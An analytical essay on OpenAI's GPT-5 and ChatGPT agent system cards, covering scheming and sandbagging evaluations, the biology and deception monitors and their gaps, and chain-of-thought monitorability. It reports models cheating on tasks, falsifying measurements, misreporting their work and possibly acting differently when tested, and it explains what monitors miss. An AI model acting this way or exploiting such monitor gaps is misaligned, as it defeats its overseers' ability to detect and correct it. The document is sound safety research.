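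The withdrawal removes one argument that GPT-5 behaved well because it was being tested, but it doesn't show that the model behaved the same when it wasn't being watched. GPT-5 showed grader awareness in 48% of samples and alignment evaluation awareness in 14%. Apollo still couldn't rule out that it behaved better in the tests than it would elsewhere. To find out, Apollo wanted to vary how obviously artificial the environments were, or to insert and suppress thoughts about testing in the model's reasoning. Either experiment would be much more informative than a correlation because it would change the model's awareness directly.

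Awareness of a grader doesn't necessarily make a model more honest, either. Grader awareness appeared in 72% of the samples in which GPT-5 acted covertly, compared with 48% of all samples, so covert action was nearly three times as common when the model reasoned about grading. Differences between environments might explain this, but a model that thinks about how to earn a high score may also be more likely to cheat.

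### METR's tests of autonomy

METR was more concerned with what GPT-5 could do than with how it was inclined to behave. It tested the model for three weeks, with access to its reasoning in some of the assessments. According to OpenAI, METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to:

- speed up AI researchers' work more than tenfold;
- significantly mislead researchers about its capabilities, or sabotage AI development;
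- be capable of rogue replication, in which a model copies itself and operates outside anyone's control.

METR thought these conclusions held with some margin and would probably remain true after another improvement no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5.

METR mainly measured GPT-5's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do software tasks that the model completes half the time. It was about 2 hours 15 minutes (95% confidence interval 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes), compared with 1 hour 30 minutes for o3. GPT-5 would still fail half the tasks of that length, and a long plan for sabotage or replication would probably need much greater reliability. METR also identified at least seven tasks that GPT-5 never completed, and was confident that these failures reflected real limits on its ability.

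Other results in the card also show limits to GPT-5's abilities. Without hints, GPT-5 completed none of five simulated network attacks in 30 attempts at each. It could explain the causes of only 2% of a set of problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. Pattern Labs, a security company, found that GPT-5 solved 8 of 14 medium cyber challenges but none of the 4 hard ones. However, its average success rate on challenges about avoiding detection was 51%, so it had some of the skills a misaligned agent would need to evade oversight.

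OpenAI treats test scores as lower bounds, and one odd result shows why. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini completed one of the simulated network attacks twice without hints. OpenAI thinks it did better than the larger model because the larger model typically stopped working sooner, so the larger model's low score may understate its ability.

### METR's check for sandbagging

The low scores would be misleading if GPT-5 had failed on purpose, which is called sandbagging. METR used a monitor based on o4-mini, another OpenAI reasoning model, to check 789 runs for this and found no clear evidence of it. People also read some of GPT-5's reasoning and found that it sometimes recognized it was in a test and changed its approach to suit the kind of test. In one run, it correctly named METR and the exact task, but in others it misidentified the test or the organization running it.

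METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that automated review of GPT-5's reasoning also revealed many cases of cheating. The cheating counts against the model's alignment, but its discovery makes the sandbagging check somewhat more credible, because GPT-5 often revealed misconduct in its reasoning. A model good at hiding its intentions would presumably have hidden the cheating as well.

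METR also asked OpenAI about matters that outside tests couldn't settle. It needed three assumptions to hold, and OpenAI gave assurances on each:

- **Training hadn't made the results misleading.** OpenAI said that it hadn't artificially suppressed relevant capabilities or directly trained GPT-5 to hide misaligned reasoning.
- **The model's ability to sandbag or sabotage hadn't suddenly jumped.** OpenAI said that the capabilities METR measured matched the trend in training compute. It knew of no particular reason to think the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume.
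- **OpenAI's own evidence agreed with METR's.** OpenAI said that it knew of nothing that directly contradicted the main results, and of no internal tools or methods that would drastically improve the model's performance.

These answers made METR much more confident than it had been in earlier pre-release evaluations. METR acknowledged that its tests had no rigorous countermeasures against sandbagging, so a sufficiently capable model could have defeated the tests. It thought doing so consistently and undetected would have required an unlikely jump in ability. This argument is reasonable because a model that struggles with tasks that take a few hours probably can't maintain a coordinated deception across hundreds of runs. But METR relied on OpenAI's assurances, which the public can't check, to rule out such a jump.

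METR also pointed out that if it had found a serious risk of sabotage or rogue replication, the best time to act would already have passed. A company uses a model internally before releasing it, and thieves could steal its weights during that period. METR therefore wanted such assessments done before or during training, or with enough margin to cover the next stage of development.

METR's margin for GPT-5 proved useful for at least one later model. GPT-5's time horizon was 1.5 times o3's, and another increase of that size would bring it to just under three and a half hours. In November 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and judged it a low-risk, incremental improvement. But the upper end of its estimate was 5 hours 50 minutes, so the model might have been outside the margin by this measure.

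Seven months later, the same method no longer gave a useful limit when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated with its standard agent software. Its estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if attempts to cheat counted as failures, 71 hours (with an interval from 13 to 11,400) if they were discarded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement. It still judged that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend.

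### The case OpenAI could have made

Lack of Autonomous Capability had the most support of the framework's misalignment claims in August 2025. OpenAI could have argued that GPT-5 was unlikely to sustain a long plan, that it failed to carry out complete network attacks, and that METR had found no clear evidence that it was hiding its ability. OpenAI also had a result more specific to biological attacks. SecureBio tested whether models could program a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA, and the helpful-only version of GPT-5 scored 0.15, against a human baseline of 0.22. SecureBio's findings indicated that the model could help with only part of the process.

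That would have been a reasonable preliminary case for a model acting alone. It would have been weaker for a model that persuaded or hired people to do the physical work, since software tests provide little evidence about its ability to do that. METR's conclusions also weren't about biological weapons, so OpenAI would have had to explain why the model's limits on software tasks mattered for a biological attack.

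The case for Value Alignment was much weaker. GPT-5 was less deceptive than o3 on most tests, but that improvement alone doesn't meet the framework's standard. GPT-5 falsified measurements when given a strongly worded goal, sometimes broke promises, and cheated on METR's tasks. None of this shows that it had a goal of causing severe harm. Apollo expected its failures to be similar to those of other leading models at the time, such as deleting tests or inventing data.

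In September 2025, OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* argued that models then in use had little opportunity for significantly harmful scheming. The company also said it had no evidence that they could suddenly begin such scheming. The lack of opportunity may have been OpenAI's strongest argument about GPT-5's conduct. It fits System Architecture and Lack of Autonomous Capability better than Value Alignment, because it concerns what a model can do in its setting. The argument weakens as companies give agents more access and longer tasks.

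In the same research, OpenAI and Apollo trained a version of o3 to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting, and its rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4%. They still found rare, serious failures, and OpenAI warned that the model might have become better at recognizing tests. The 13% starting rate is well above the 8% and 5% that Apollo reported for o3 in its GPT-5 work. These rates are useful for comparing models on the same tests, but they aren't a fixed property of a model.

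### When a model recognizes a test

Evaluation awareness matters because a test that finds no misbehavior is good evidence of alignment only if a misaligned model would probably have done worse. Suppose a model deceives people in 10% of the situations it believes are real and never in those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes half of its tests, testers will see deception in 5% of runs and have good reason to worry. If it recognizes 99%, they will see deception in only 0.1% and may conclude that the model is safe.

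By this reasoning, GPT-5's stated awareness of being tested weakened the evidence but didn't make it worthless. The model said it recognized an alignment test in only 14% of Apollo's samples, though the true figure would be higher if it sometimes recognized one without saying so. It might also recognize serious tests more easily than trivial ones, in which case the average would understate the problem. Failures are informative whether or not the model suspected a test. If GPT-5 falsified a record while suspecting one, the suspicion wasn't enough to stop it, although a model might also behave more carelessly in a situation it considers fake.

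The capability tests are less vulnerable to this problem than the tests of values. A model can look honest just by telling the truth while someone is watching, but to look incapable it has to fail convincingly on many tasks without revealing why in its written reasoning. That was probably too difficult for GPT-5, but it becomes easier as models improve.

After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR was somewhat reassured by the model's obvious misconduct, because OpenAI had detected and reported it and would probably have noticed more dangerous tendencies too. METR said it might worry more if future models showed far fewer faults, since those models could have learned to evade detection. To tell whether a model was better aligned or better at hiding misconduct, outside testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems, which they don't get in an ordinary evaluation before release.

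### OpenAI's models in late 2026

Newer models have become more honest on OpenAI's tests but also harder to evaluate. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra and failed to admit that a search tool was unavailable ten times as often. But Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of Apollo's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that OpenAI found in November that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and showed more signs of evaluation awareness. The same month, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting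 harder to measure.

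## How the monitors worked and what they measured

OpenAI describes two monitors in its 2025 system cards. One checked ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 conversations for dangerous biology content and could block an answer before the user saw it. The other read the chain of thought in a sample of conversations so that OpenAI could estimate how often its models deceive people. OpenAI presents only the biology monitor as a safeguard.

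### The two-tier biology monitor

The biology monitor first uses a fast classifier to check whether a piece of text is about biology. If it is, a slower reasoning model identifies which part of OpenAI's taxonomy of biological threats the text belongs to, if any, and this determines whether the user may see it.

The taxonomy has three main categories. Weaponization covers help that has almost no legitimate use. High-risk dual-use biology covers help that would let someone design, modify, grow or deploy a self-replicating agent, even if the purpose is to make a vaccine. Low-risk dual-use biology covers general explanations that wouldn't directly enable anyone to do laboratory work. The two dual-use categories are the hardest to tell apart, because the difference depends on how much practical detail an answer contains.

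The monitor runs on all traffic for ChatGPT agent and for GPT-5's reasoning models in ChatGPT. It checks the user's messages, the model's calls to external tools, and the final output. In the API, OpenAI may withhold an answer from a flagged user until the monitor has cleared it, or interrupt the model partway through the answer.

OpenAI acknowledged that the ChatGPT agent version of the monitor might let a user briefly see forbidden information outside the final answer, such as in a summary of the agent's reasoning, even if it then blocked the answer. OpenAI thought these glimpses were unlikely to be detailed enough to do harm.

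### How well the biology monitor did in tests

OpenAI tested the two tiers separately, on different material.

| | Topical classifier | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Tell biology from other subjects | Tell dangerous biology from other biology |
| Test set | Text resembling ordinary traffic, with synthetic labels | Deliberately hard cases, labelled by biology experts |
| Recall | 0.960 | 0.838 |
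| Precision | 0.737 | 0.647 |

Recall is the share of bad cases a monitor catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. OpenAI prioritized recall and accepted more false alarms. The reasoning monitor rechecks what the classifier flags, so the classifier's false alarms do little harm. But a false alarm from the reasoning monitor can block a legitimate scientist's answer, and about 35% of its flags in this test were wrong.

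The system catches dangerous text only if both tiers flag it. Multiplying the two recalls (0.960 × 0.838) gives about 0.80, which would mean that the system misses about one dangerous text in five.

That figure is only illustrative, because the test sets differ. The classifier's 0.960 is its recall for all biology content. Instructions for making a weapon might be easier to recognize as biology than a passing mention of an enzyme, or harder if someone had disguised them. The reasoning monitor's 0.838 comes from cases OpenAI chose for their difficulty, including jailbreaks that had gotten past an earlier version of the monitor, so its recall is probably higher on more typical requests. To measure the whole system's recall, OpenAI would need to run one set of dangerous conversations through both tiers and count how many the system stopped.

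For GPT-5, OpenAI used the same monitor models and reprinted the same results without repeating the tests. This is mostly reasonable, since the monitor classifies text, and a dangerous protocol looks much the same whichever model wrote it. But OpenAI had introduced a new training method for GPT-5, safe completions, which teaches a model to give as much safe help as it can instead of just refusing. A model trained this way may write more answers close to the line between acceptable and forbidden detail, which are among the hardest for the monitor to get right.

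OpenAI got some newer evidence from red-teamers who attacked GPT-5. On a platform run by Gray Swan, they made 28,367 attempts to extract weapons information and submitted 277 good jailbreak reports. OpenAI sorted the reports into six kinds and examined ten examples of each. The monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60 examples, and the other two were grading errors.

This is a good result, but ten examples of the same kind of jailbreak probably succeed or fail together, so the check is closer to six independent tests than to 58. A monitor that missed a quarter of all kinds of jailbreak would still have about an 18% chance of catching all six kinds tested.

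The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder test of the monitor, because OpenAI gave the institute inside information such as the monitor's design and reasoning. The institute found one jailbreak that got past every layer. OpenAI was patching the jailbreak when it published the card, and argued that anyone developing such an attack would have set off numerous flags and eventually lost their account.

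### Which harmful actions by a model the biology monitor would miss

The biology monitor classifies content regardless of whose idea it was, so it could also stop a misaligned agent from sending out dangerous instructions.

Most of the harms that the framework associates with misaligned models do not involve biology. If an agent deleted a security log, copied its own weights to another server or falsified a safety test, the classifier would have nothing to flag, so the activity would never reach the reasoning monitor. Even within biology, the monitor checks for dangerous help, not sabotage. An agent that quietly altered the results of a vaccine study might write nothing that falls under the taxonomy.

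FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, tested ChatGPT agent for 40 hours and found three partial vulnerabilities, which overcame some layers of defence but not all. It also warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, so monitoring could be a single point of failure if someone compromised it. FAR.AI still considered monitoring reasoning more robust than monitoring only the final output, because the monitor can then take the model's intent into account. Overall, it found the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested.

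Its description differs slightly from OpenAI's, which doesn't list the agent's reasoning among the things the biology monitor scans. The public summary therefore doesn't make clear how much of that reasoning the monitor could read.

ChatGPT agent's training failed to produce a safe answer to 12.1% of the hardest prompts. If the monitor caught 80% of those unsafe answers, users would receive unsafe answers to about 2.4% of the prompts, compared with 12.1% if the monitor stopped working. The 12.1% and 80% figures again come from different test sets, so 2.4% is only a rough estimate.

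The safeguards depend more on the monitor if the model itself is misaligned, because the other layer, refusal training, then offers little protection.

### The chain-of-thought monitor for deception

OpenAI built the deception monitor for research, to measure how often its models mislead users in ordinary conversations. It had previously found that reading a model's chain of thought was a very effective way to detect misbehaviour during training. It then applied the same techniques to a large set of conversations, chosen to represent real use, from o3 and a near-final version of GPT-5's reasoning model.

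The chain of thought can reveal deception that isn't visible in the answer. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a report, and the model can't open the file but writes a confident summary anyway. A reader may be unable to tell from the answer alone that the summary is invented, but the chain of thought may include a remark that the file didn't load.

The monitor flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. OpenAI checked the monitor against an internal dataset of deceptive and honest conversations and estimated 81% precision and 84% recall. The recall is close to the biology monitor's 0.838 only by coincidence, since the two monitors detected different things in different material.

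OpenAI then sorted the flagged responses by type. GPT-5 did better than o3 in every category except leaving out citations that its instructions required, and in many of those cases there were no relevant sources to cite. Some of the other deception was also minor, but OpenAI called it concerning that its models might still deceive users in a small fraction of interactions.

### Adjusting the deception rates for errors

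The flagged share isn't the same as the share of deceptive responses, because the monitor raises some false alarms and misses some deception. A simple formula corrects for both:

adjusted rate = flagged share × precision ÷ recall

Out of 10,000 GPT-5 responses, the monitor would flag 210. With 81% precision, about 170 of those would be deceptive. If these 170 are 84% of all the deceptive responses, the total is just over 200, or 2.0%. The same calculation gives 4.6% for o3. The adjusted rates are close to the original ones because the false alarms and misses nearly cancel.

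The calculation assumes the monitor was as precise on ordinary conversations as it was on OpenAI's validation dataset. This may not be true, because precision depends on how common deception is in the sample. If nearly every conversation is honest, even a monitor with a low false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags.

Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 conversations in the validation dataset were deceptive. With 84% recall, the monitor would catch 42 of them. With 81% precision, it would also wrongly flag about 10 of the 950 honest conversations, a false alarm rate of about 1%. At that rate, about 100 of the 210 flags on GPT-5's ordinary responses would be wrong, and the adjusted rate would be about 1.3% instead of 2.0%. o3's adjusted rate would hardly change, at 4.5%, because deception is more common in its responses.

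If deception was rarer in the validation dataset than in ordinary use, the true rate for GPT-5 would be higher than 2.0%. But if the recall is right, it couldn't be higher than 2.5%, which would be the rate if the monitor never raised a false alarm.

The 84% recall is more uncertain because it depends on which kinds of deception were in the validation dataset and how OpenAI identified them, which OpenAI doesn't explain in the card. If people labelled conversations as deceptive by reading the chain of thought, the 84% would exclude any deception that left no trace there.

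The comparison between GPT-5 and o3 is more reliable than either model's rate alone, because OpenAI used the same monitor for both and many of its errors should affect both similarly. This holds only if GPT-5's reasoning was about as revealing as o3's. If GPT-5 was just as deceptive but its reasoning showed less of the deception, the number of flags would also have fallen.

### A measurement that some readers took for a safeguard

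OpenAI reported the deception results as a study of its models' behaviour. It says the monitor helps it identify problems and decide which to work on first, so any benefit to users would come later, through better training. It doesn't describe the monitor as blocking responses, alerting staff or running on every conversation after GPT-5's release.

The study involved a near-final version of GPT-5, and its figures are about deception. They aren't evidence that OpenAI could detect a plan to build a weapon or attack a network. Shortly after the release, AEI's *Reading the Mind of the Machine* (2025) mistakenly described the study as OpenAI monitoring GPT-5's reasoning in real-world production for "deception and harmful intent". The mistake is understandable because the same system card covers a biology monitor that does run on live traffic.

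The monitor also wasn't precise enough to block answers without annoying people, because roughly one in five of the responses it flagged were honest.

### How the two monitors compare with the framework's oversight claim

The table compares both monitors with what OpenAI would need for Reliable and Robust System Oversight, one of the framework's five misalignment claims.

| What the claim calls for | Biology monitor | Deception monitor |
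|---|---|---|
| Detecting harmful actions by the model | Only if they involve dangerous biology | Only if the model misleads its user |
| Preventing the harm | Blocks content in real time | No blocking described |
| Tests with an adversarial agent | Tested against human attackers who wanted the model's help | Checked against a dataset of past conversations |
| High recall in those tests | 0.838, but on hard prompts and answers | 84%, but on the internal dataset |

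Neither monitor would have supported the claim in August 2025, and OpenAI didn't say that either did. The biology monitor could prevent harm but covered only biology. OpenAI used the deception monitor, which could detect a wider range of misconduct, only for research.

Combining the monitors wouldn't have closed the gap either, because nobody had tested them against an agent that was trying to cause harm. Human red-teamers are a reasonable substitute when the danger comes from people, who try to get the model to produce forbidden content that a monitor can look for. A misaligned agent may already have the information it needs and need only to act without being noticed. Catching it requires a monitor that can recognize a harmful action during ordinary work.

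By 2026, OpenAI could read a model's reasoning automatically and interrupt a model in real time. That year, it made these abilities the main parts of a system that monitored models working inside the company for misalignment, then extended a similar system to Astra's customers.

### Why the reasoning has to be readable

A chain-of-thought monitor works only if the reasoning contains the relevant information in a form the monitor can interpret. OpenAI calls this property monitorability. On 24 April 2026, more than eight months after GPT-5's release, OpenAI added a section of monitorability tests to the model's system card.

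The day before, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had released most of the test data. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* explains why OpenAI measures monitorability instead of faithfulness. A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. But a model doing long multiplication might not write down that 2 × 2 = 4, and any competent reader could still follow it. Complete faithfulness is therefore stricter than a monitor needs, and Guan and colleagues think it may be impossible to measure.

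The Preparedness Framework lists reasoning provided "faithfully and interpretably" among the possible safeguards. The newer standard is whether a monitor reaches the right conclusion, which is more practical because researchers can test it without knowing everything that happened inside the model.

OpenAI's tests come in three types, which *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) also used on a different model:

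- **Intervention tests** change something in the model's input, such as adding a hint to a question. If the model's behaviour changes, the monitor has to infer from the reasoning that the change had an influence.
- **Process tests** use problems that can be solved in only a limited number of ways, and the monitor has to work out which way the model took.
- **Outcome-property tests** use tasks designed so that researchers know something about the result in advance. If a coding task is impossible, for example, a model that appears to succeed must have cheated, and the monitor has to find evidence of this.

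The intervention tests address a known weakness, which is that a model's reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. According to AEI's article, models in Anthropic's research often changed their answers because of a hint but didn't mention the hint in their reasoning.

OpenAI scores the monitor with g-mean², which in its basic form multiplies the share of positive cases the monitor flags by the share of negative cases it doesn't flag. A monitor that gets 90% of each right scores 0.81, while one that flags everything scores zero because it gets every negative case wrong.

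OpenAI used GPT-5 as the monitor in 13 evaluations across 24 environments. It found that monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Longer reasoning was generally more monitorable, and GPT-5's reasoning was on average more monitorable than o3's.

That last result makes it less likely that GPT-5 received fewer flags than o3 in the deception study just because it was better at keeping deception out of its reasoning. It doesn't rule out that explanation, because an average over 24 environments may not apply to deception in everyday conversations. The result also came too late to inform the decision to release GPT-5.

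### Removing noise from the monitorability scores

Guan and colleagues also corrected a statistical flaw in the intervention tests. For each problem, they sample the model 30 times with the change to its input and 30 times without it. Even when the change has no real effect, chance will make it appear to have one in about half of cases, and the monitor then loses points for failing to explain random variation.

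A stricter cut-off helps, but it makes effects look larger than they are if researchers use the same samples to choose the problems and to measure the effects. This happens because many of the problems that pass will have unusually lucky samples. The new method therefore uses 18 of every 30 samples to decide whether an effect is probably real, and the other 12 to score the monitor.

The correction changed the interpretation of at least one result. In a test of sandbagging, monitorability had seemed to drop late in a training run, as though the model was learning to hide its behavior. With the new method, too few problems showed a real effect for OpenAI to report a score. The model apparently had little to hide, because it wasn't sandbagging on most of them.

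### Controllability

GPT-5's card also adds tests of controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about what it writes in its chain of thought. The tests use harmless instructions as a proxy for whether a model could hide incriminating thoughts. A model that can't reliably shape its reasoning when a user asks it to would probably struggle to keep such thoughts out of it. OpenAI found that GPT-5 had low controllability, similar to o3's. Longer reasoning is harder for a model to control, so OpenAI compared models at similar reasoning lengths.

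This supports the use of chain-of-thought monitoring on GPT-5, but a single score can be misleading. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, distinguish between adding something to the reasoning, changing its style, and leaving something out. Across twelve models, those that were good at numbering their sentences or writing in capitals tended to be good at other additions and style changes, but not at leaving things out. The average correlation between skill at additions and style changes and skill at leaving things out was −0.29.

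Models better at adding or restyling text tended to be more monitorable, while those better at leaving information out were often less so. Van Deventer and colleagues therefore recommend reporting omission ability separately, which OpenAI's written conclusion about GPT-5 doesn't do. A low overall score is reassuring mainly to the extent that the model is also bad at omission, because omissions would deprive a monitor of evidence.

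### Keeping the chain of thought informative

If developers penalize a model during training for writing bad thoughts, it may learn to hide them, so OpenAI aims to avoid putting strong pressure directly on the chain of thought.

OpenAI accidentally graded the reasoning of some later models during reinforcement learning. It investigated and concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the reviewer would otherwise have had about deploying those models. That assessment is fairly favourable, but it leaves some doubt about monitoring models' reasoning, a safeguard that OpenAI increasingly relies on.

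GPT-5's good results also don't carry over to newer models. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Astra's system card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. Forkast reported that controllability rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for Astra. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and it thinks the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. But it concluded that it needs ways to audit a model's alignment without relying on the chain of thought.

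The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends developing standards for measuring monitorability and making it a key metric in decisions about developing and deploying models. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework sets no minimum for monitorability, so a model could become much harder to monitor without crossing any of the framework's thresholds.

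## How the Safety Advisory Group judged the safeguards

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) assesses whether the monitors and other safeguards reduce risk enough for OpenAI to release a model. It found them sufficient against biological and chemical risks for both ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. OpenAI published one sentence about each finding.

### What the SAG considers

Under section 4.2 of the Preparedness Framework, the SAG bases its judgement on four things:

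- how capable the model is in the Tracked Category, according to the Capabilities Report;
- the associated risks of severe harm, as the threat model describes them, with advice from internal or outside experts where needed;
- the safeguards and how well they work, according to the Safeguards Report;
- the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the threshold, including any public evidence of how those companies protect them.

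The baseline matters for misuse because a terrorist can choose between models. If a rival sells a model that is just as good at biology but has weak safeguards, OpenAI's safeguards will prevent fewer attacks. The baseline matters much less for misalignment, because a rival's unsafe agent doesn't make OpenAI's agent any safer. OpenAI doesn't mention rivals' models when explaining why the safeguards were sufficient for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, so outsiders can't tell whether this comparison affected either decision.

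The SAG then has three options. It can recommend deployment if it is confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk, or it can ask for more tests of them. If it finds the safeguards insufficient, it can recommend stronger ones or a different kind of deployment, such as a release to fewer people.

OpenAI adds that the SAG will try to make its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". This is sensible when engineers can patch a filter that misses one kind of prompt, but it is harder to do when the SAG doubts a model's honesty, because the model may need retraining.

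### Who makes the decision

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the SAG's members and chair. Members serve for a year and can be reappointed. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, and the framework doesn't require a vote.

The SAG's finding is a recommendation to leadership, which decides whether to deploy and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership can also act without the SAG, which in OpenAI's words has no ability to "filibuster". The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions and demand reports from leadership. The board can reverse decisions and is the only body in the process that can overrule the chief executive.

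The committee has some independence. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* (April 2025) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of its original members but was no longer on it by September 2024, when Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University became its chair. The article also identifies the SAG's chair as Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years. OpenAI doesn't name the SAG's other members in the framework, or anyone from the group in either system card.

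SAG members may well give frank advice, but a member who often opposed releases would need the leaders they had frustrated to reappoint them. The framework has some protections against this pressure. OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decisions and reasons. Employees can check more than the public can, because they can ask for a summary of the test results and recommendations, with limits for highly sensitive information. They can also report suspected violations.

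### The two published verdicts

In the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI writes that the internal report "informed SAG's finding that these safeguards sufficiently minimize the associated risks". The sentence in the GPT-5 card is almost identical, with the words "under our Preparedness Framework" added. In both cards, the associated risks are biological and chemical.

OpenAI also says that the SAG recommended treating both releases as High. It reports no vote, dissent, numerical threshold or separate finding on misalignment, and doesn't say whether the SAG approved the safeguards immediately or asked for more evidence first.

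For GPT-5, OpenAI relied on its earlier tests of the biology monitors instead of repeating them. Reusing test results is much easier to defend for biology than it would be for misalignment, because how well a monitor catches a scheming agent depends on how that agent reasons and what it can hide. OpenAI would therefore need to retest a misalignment monitor with each substantially different model.

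### The risks that OpenAI accepted

Each card has a section on remaining risks. The main one is that someone might discover a universal jailbreak, a single method of bypassing the safeguards for nearly any forbidden request. OpenAI accepts this risk because such jailbreaks are hard to find, because people who seek dangerous biology content may lose their accounts, and because it expects to find and fix any jailbreak that becomes public. But a terrorist who found one would have good reason to keep it secret, so fixing public jailbreaks offers little protection against the most dangerous users.

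OpenAI lists five other risks across the two cards.

| Remaining risk | Release | How it could lead to harm | Why OpenAI accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy grey areas | Both | Experts disagree about what to restrict, so a user gets something dangerous | The policy leans towards refusing too much |
| Incremental leakage | Both | A user combines harmless-looking answers from several sessions | Novices gained little from ChatGPT agent in a test |
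| Visible trajectories | ChatGPT agent | A user glimpses forbidden content before the monitor blocks the final answer | The content is unlikely to be detailed enough |
| Trusted access | Both | A vetted customer has poor safety or security controls for a less restricted model | OpenAI vets customers and sets strict conditions |
| The API | GPT-5 | A developer, or a developer's customer, seeks dangerous information, and OpenAI can't easily tell which of them it is | Automated and manual checks help to tell them apart |

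In every case, the danger is that a person gets information or access. Visible trajectories come closest to a risk from the model's own behavior, because the agent produces the forbidden text, but OpenAI's concern is that a user will read it. Neither list includes an agent that pursues a harmful goal, evades a monitor or misleads its testers.

Even for misuse, some of the reasoning is weak. In the test behind the row on incremental leakage, contractors with backgrounds in science or engineering, but not biology, took two one-hour quizzes on producing anthrax or abrin, a plant toxin. They could use search engines for both quizzes but ChatGPT agent for only one. On the abrin quiz, they averaged 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it. On the anthrax quiz, they averaged 36.9% with the agent and 37.8% without it.

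OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect. The results make a large effect unlikely but don't rule out a moderate one. On the abrin quiz, OpenAI's reported margins of error are compatible with anything from a loss of about 3 percentage points to a gain of about 15.

A one-hour quiz also can't measure the risk in question, which is that a patient user might piece information together over many sessions. OpenAI's own threat model assumes that an attacker would need weeks or months. OpenAI gave the same reason for accepting this risk with GPT-5, although the novices had used ChatGPT agent instead.

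### What a misalignment finding would have needed

The internal reports may contain a finding on misaligned models. OpenAI could have published one for GPT-5 that followed the four items the framework requires in a Safeguards Report: the routes to harm and the safeguards for each, the evidence that those safeguards work, the remaining risk, and the limitations of the information.

There are at least three routes that such a report could have considered:

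| Route to severe harm | Possible safeguard or claim | Evidence in August 2025 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent orders materials and persuades or hires people to do the laboratory work | Lack of Autonomous Capability | METR's tests of autonomy and SecureBio's laboratory tests | A test of whether GPT-5 could recruit and direct people |
| The model deliberately gives a user dangerous help, disguised to get past the monitor | Reliable and Robust System Oversight | Tests of the biology monitor with human attackers | A test with a model trained to evade the monitor |
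| The model falsifies safety records at a laboratory that handles pathogens, which leads to an outbreak | Value Alignment or Instruction Alignment | Apollo's log tests, in which GPT-5 sometimes falsified measurements | A safeguard that would catch the false record |

OpenAI could argue that an accidental outbreak falls outside the High threshold, which concerns terrorism. It could make that argument in one sentence of a report, and readers could then decide whether they agreed.

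System Architecture would protect against the first route better in ChatGPT, where OpenAI controls the model's tools, than in the API, where developers can connect GPT-5 to their own tools. A single finding for both products would therefore have to either rely on what GPT-5 could do or set conditions for developers.

The remaining risk from an agent that hires people also depends on how reliably GPT-5 could carry out a long plan. METR estimated that it had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about two and a quarter hours. If a plot needed ten steps of that difficulty, and success on each was independent, GPT-5 would complete all ten about 0.1% of the time. If it noticed every failure and could retry each step once, its chance would rise to about 6%. These figures are only illustrative, since persuading a laboratory is very different from writing software.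 But they show why OpenAI would need to test whether the model can recover from mistakes, as well as how often it makes them.

The limitations would take up much of the report, since they would include the weak checks for sandbagging, GPT-5's awareness of tests and the lack of a direct measurement of Long-range Autonomy. The finding would also need an expiry condition, because METR's safety margin covered only limited further improvement.

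On this evidence, the SAG could reasonably have found the risk from an agent acting through hired people low enough, at least in ChatGPT. For disguised help, it would have done better to ask for another test. OpenAI could have taken the version of GPT-5 it already had that almost never refused, and trained it to get dangerous biology past the monitor. The case of falsified records would have been the hardest to approve if OpenAI had considered it in scope, because the available evidence counted against the model.

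### Can outsiders trust the verdict?

The best argument for trusting the group's judgment is that OpenAI let outsiders attack the safeguards and fixed much of what they found. Over four rounds of testing, the UK AI Security Institute discovered seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched them all. In a separate campaign, 16 experienced red-teamers with relevant doctorates made 179 submissions. Sixteen of these exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that the content was acceptable.

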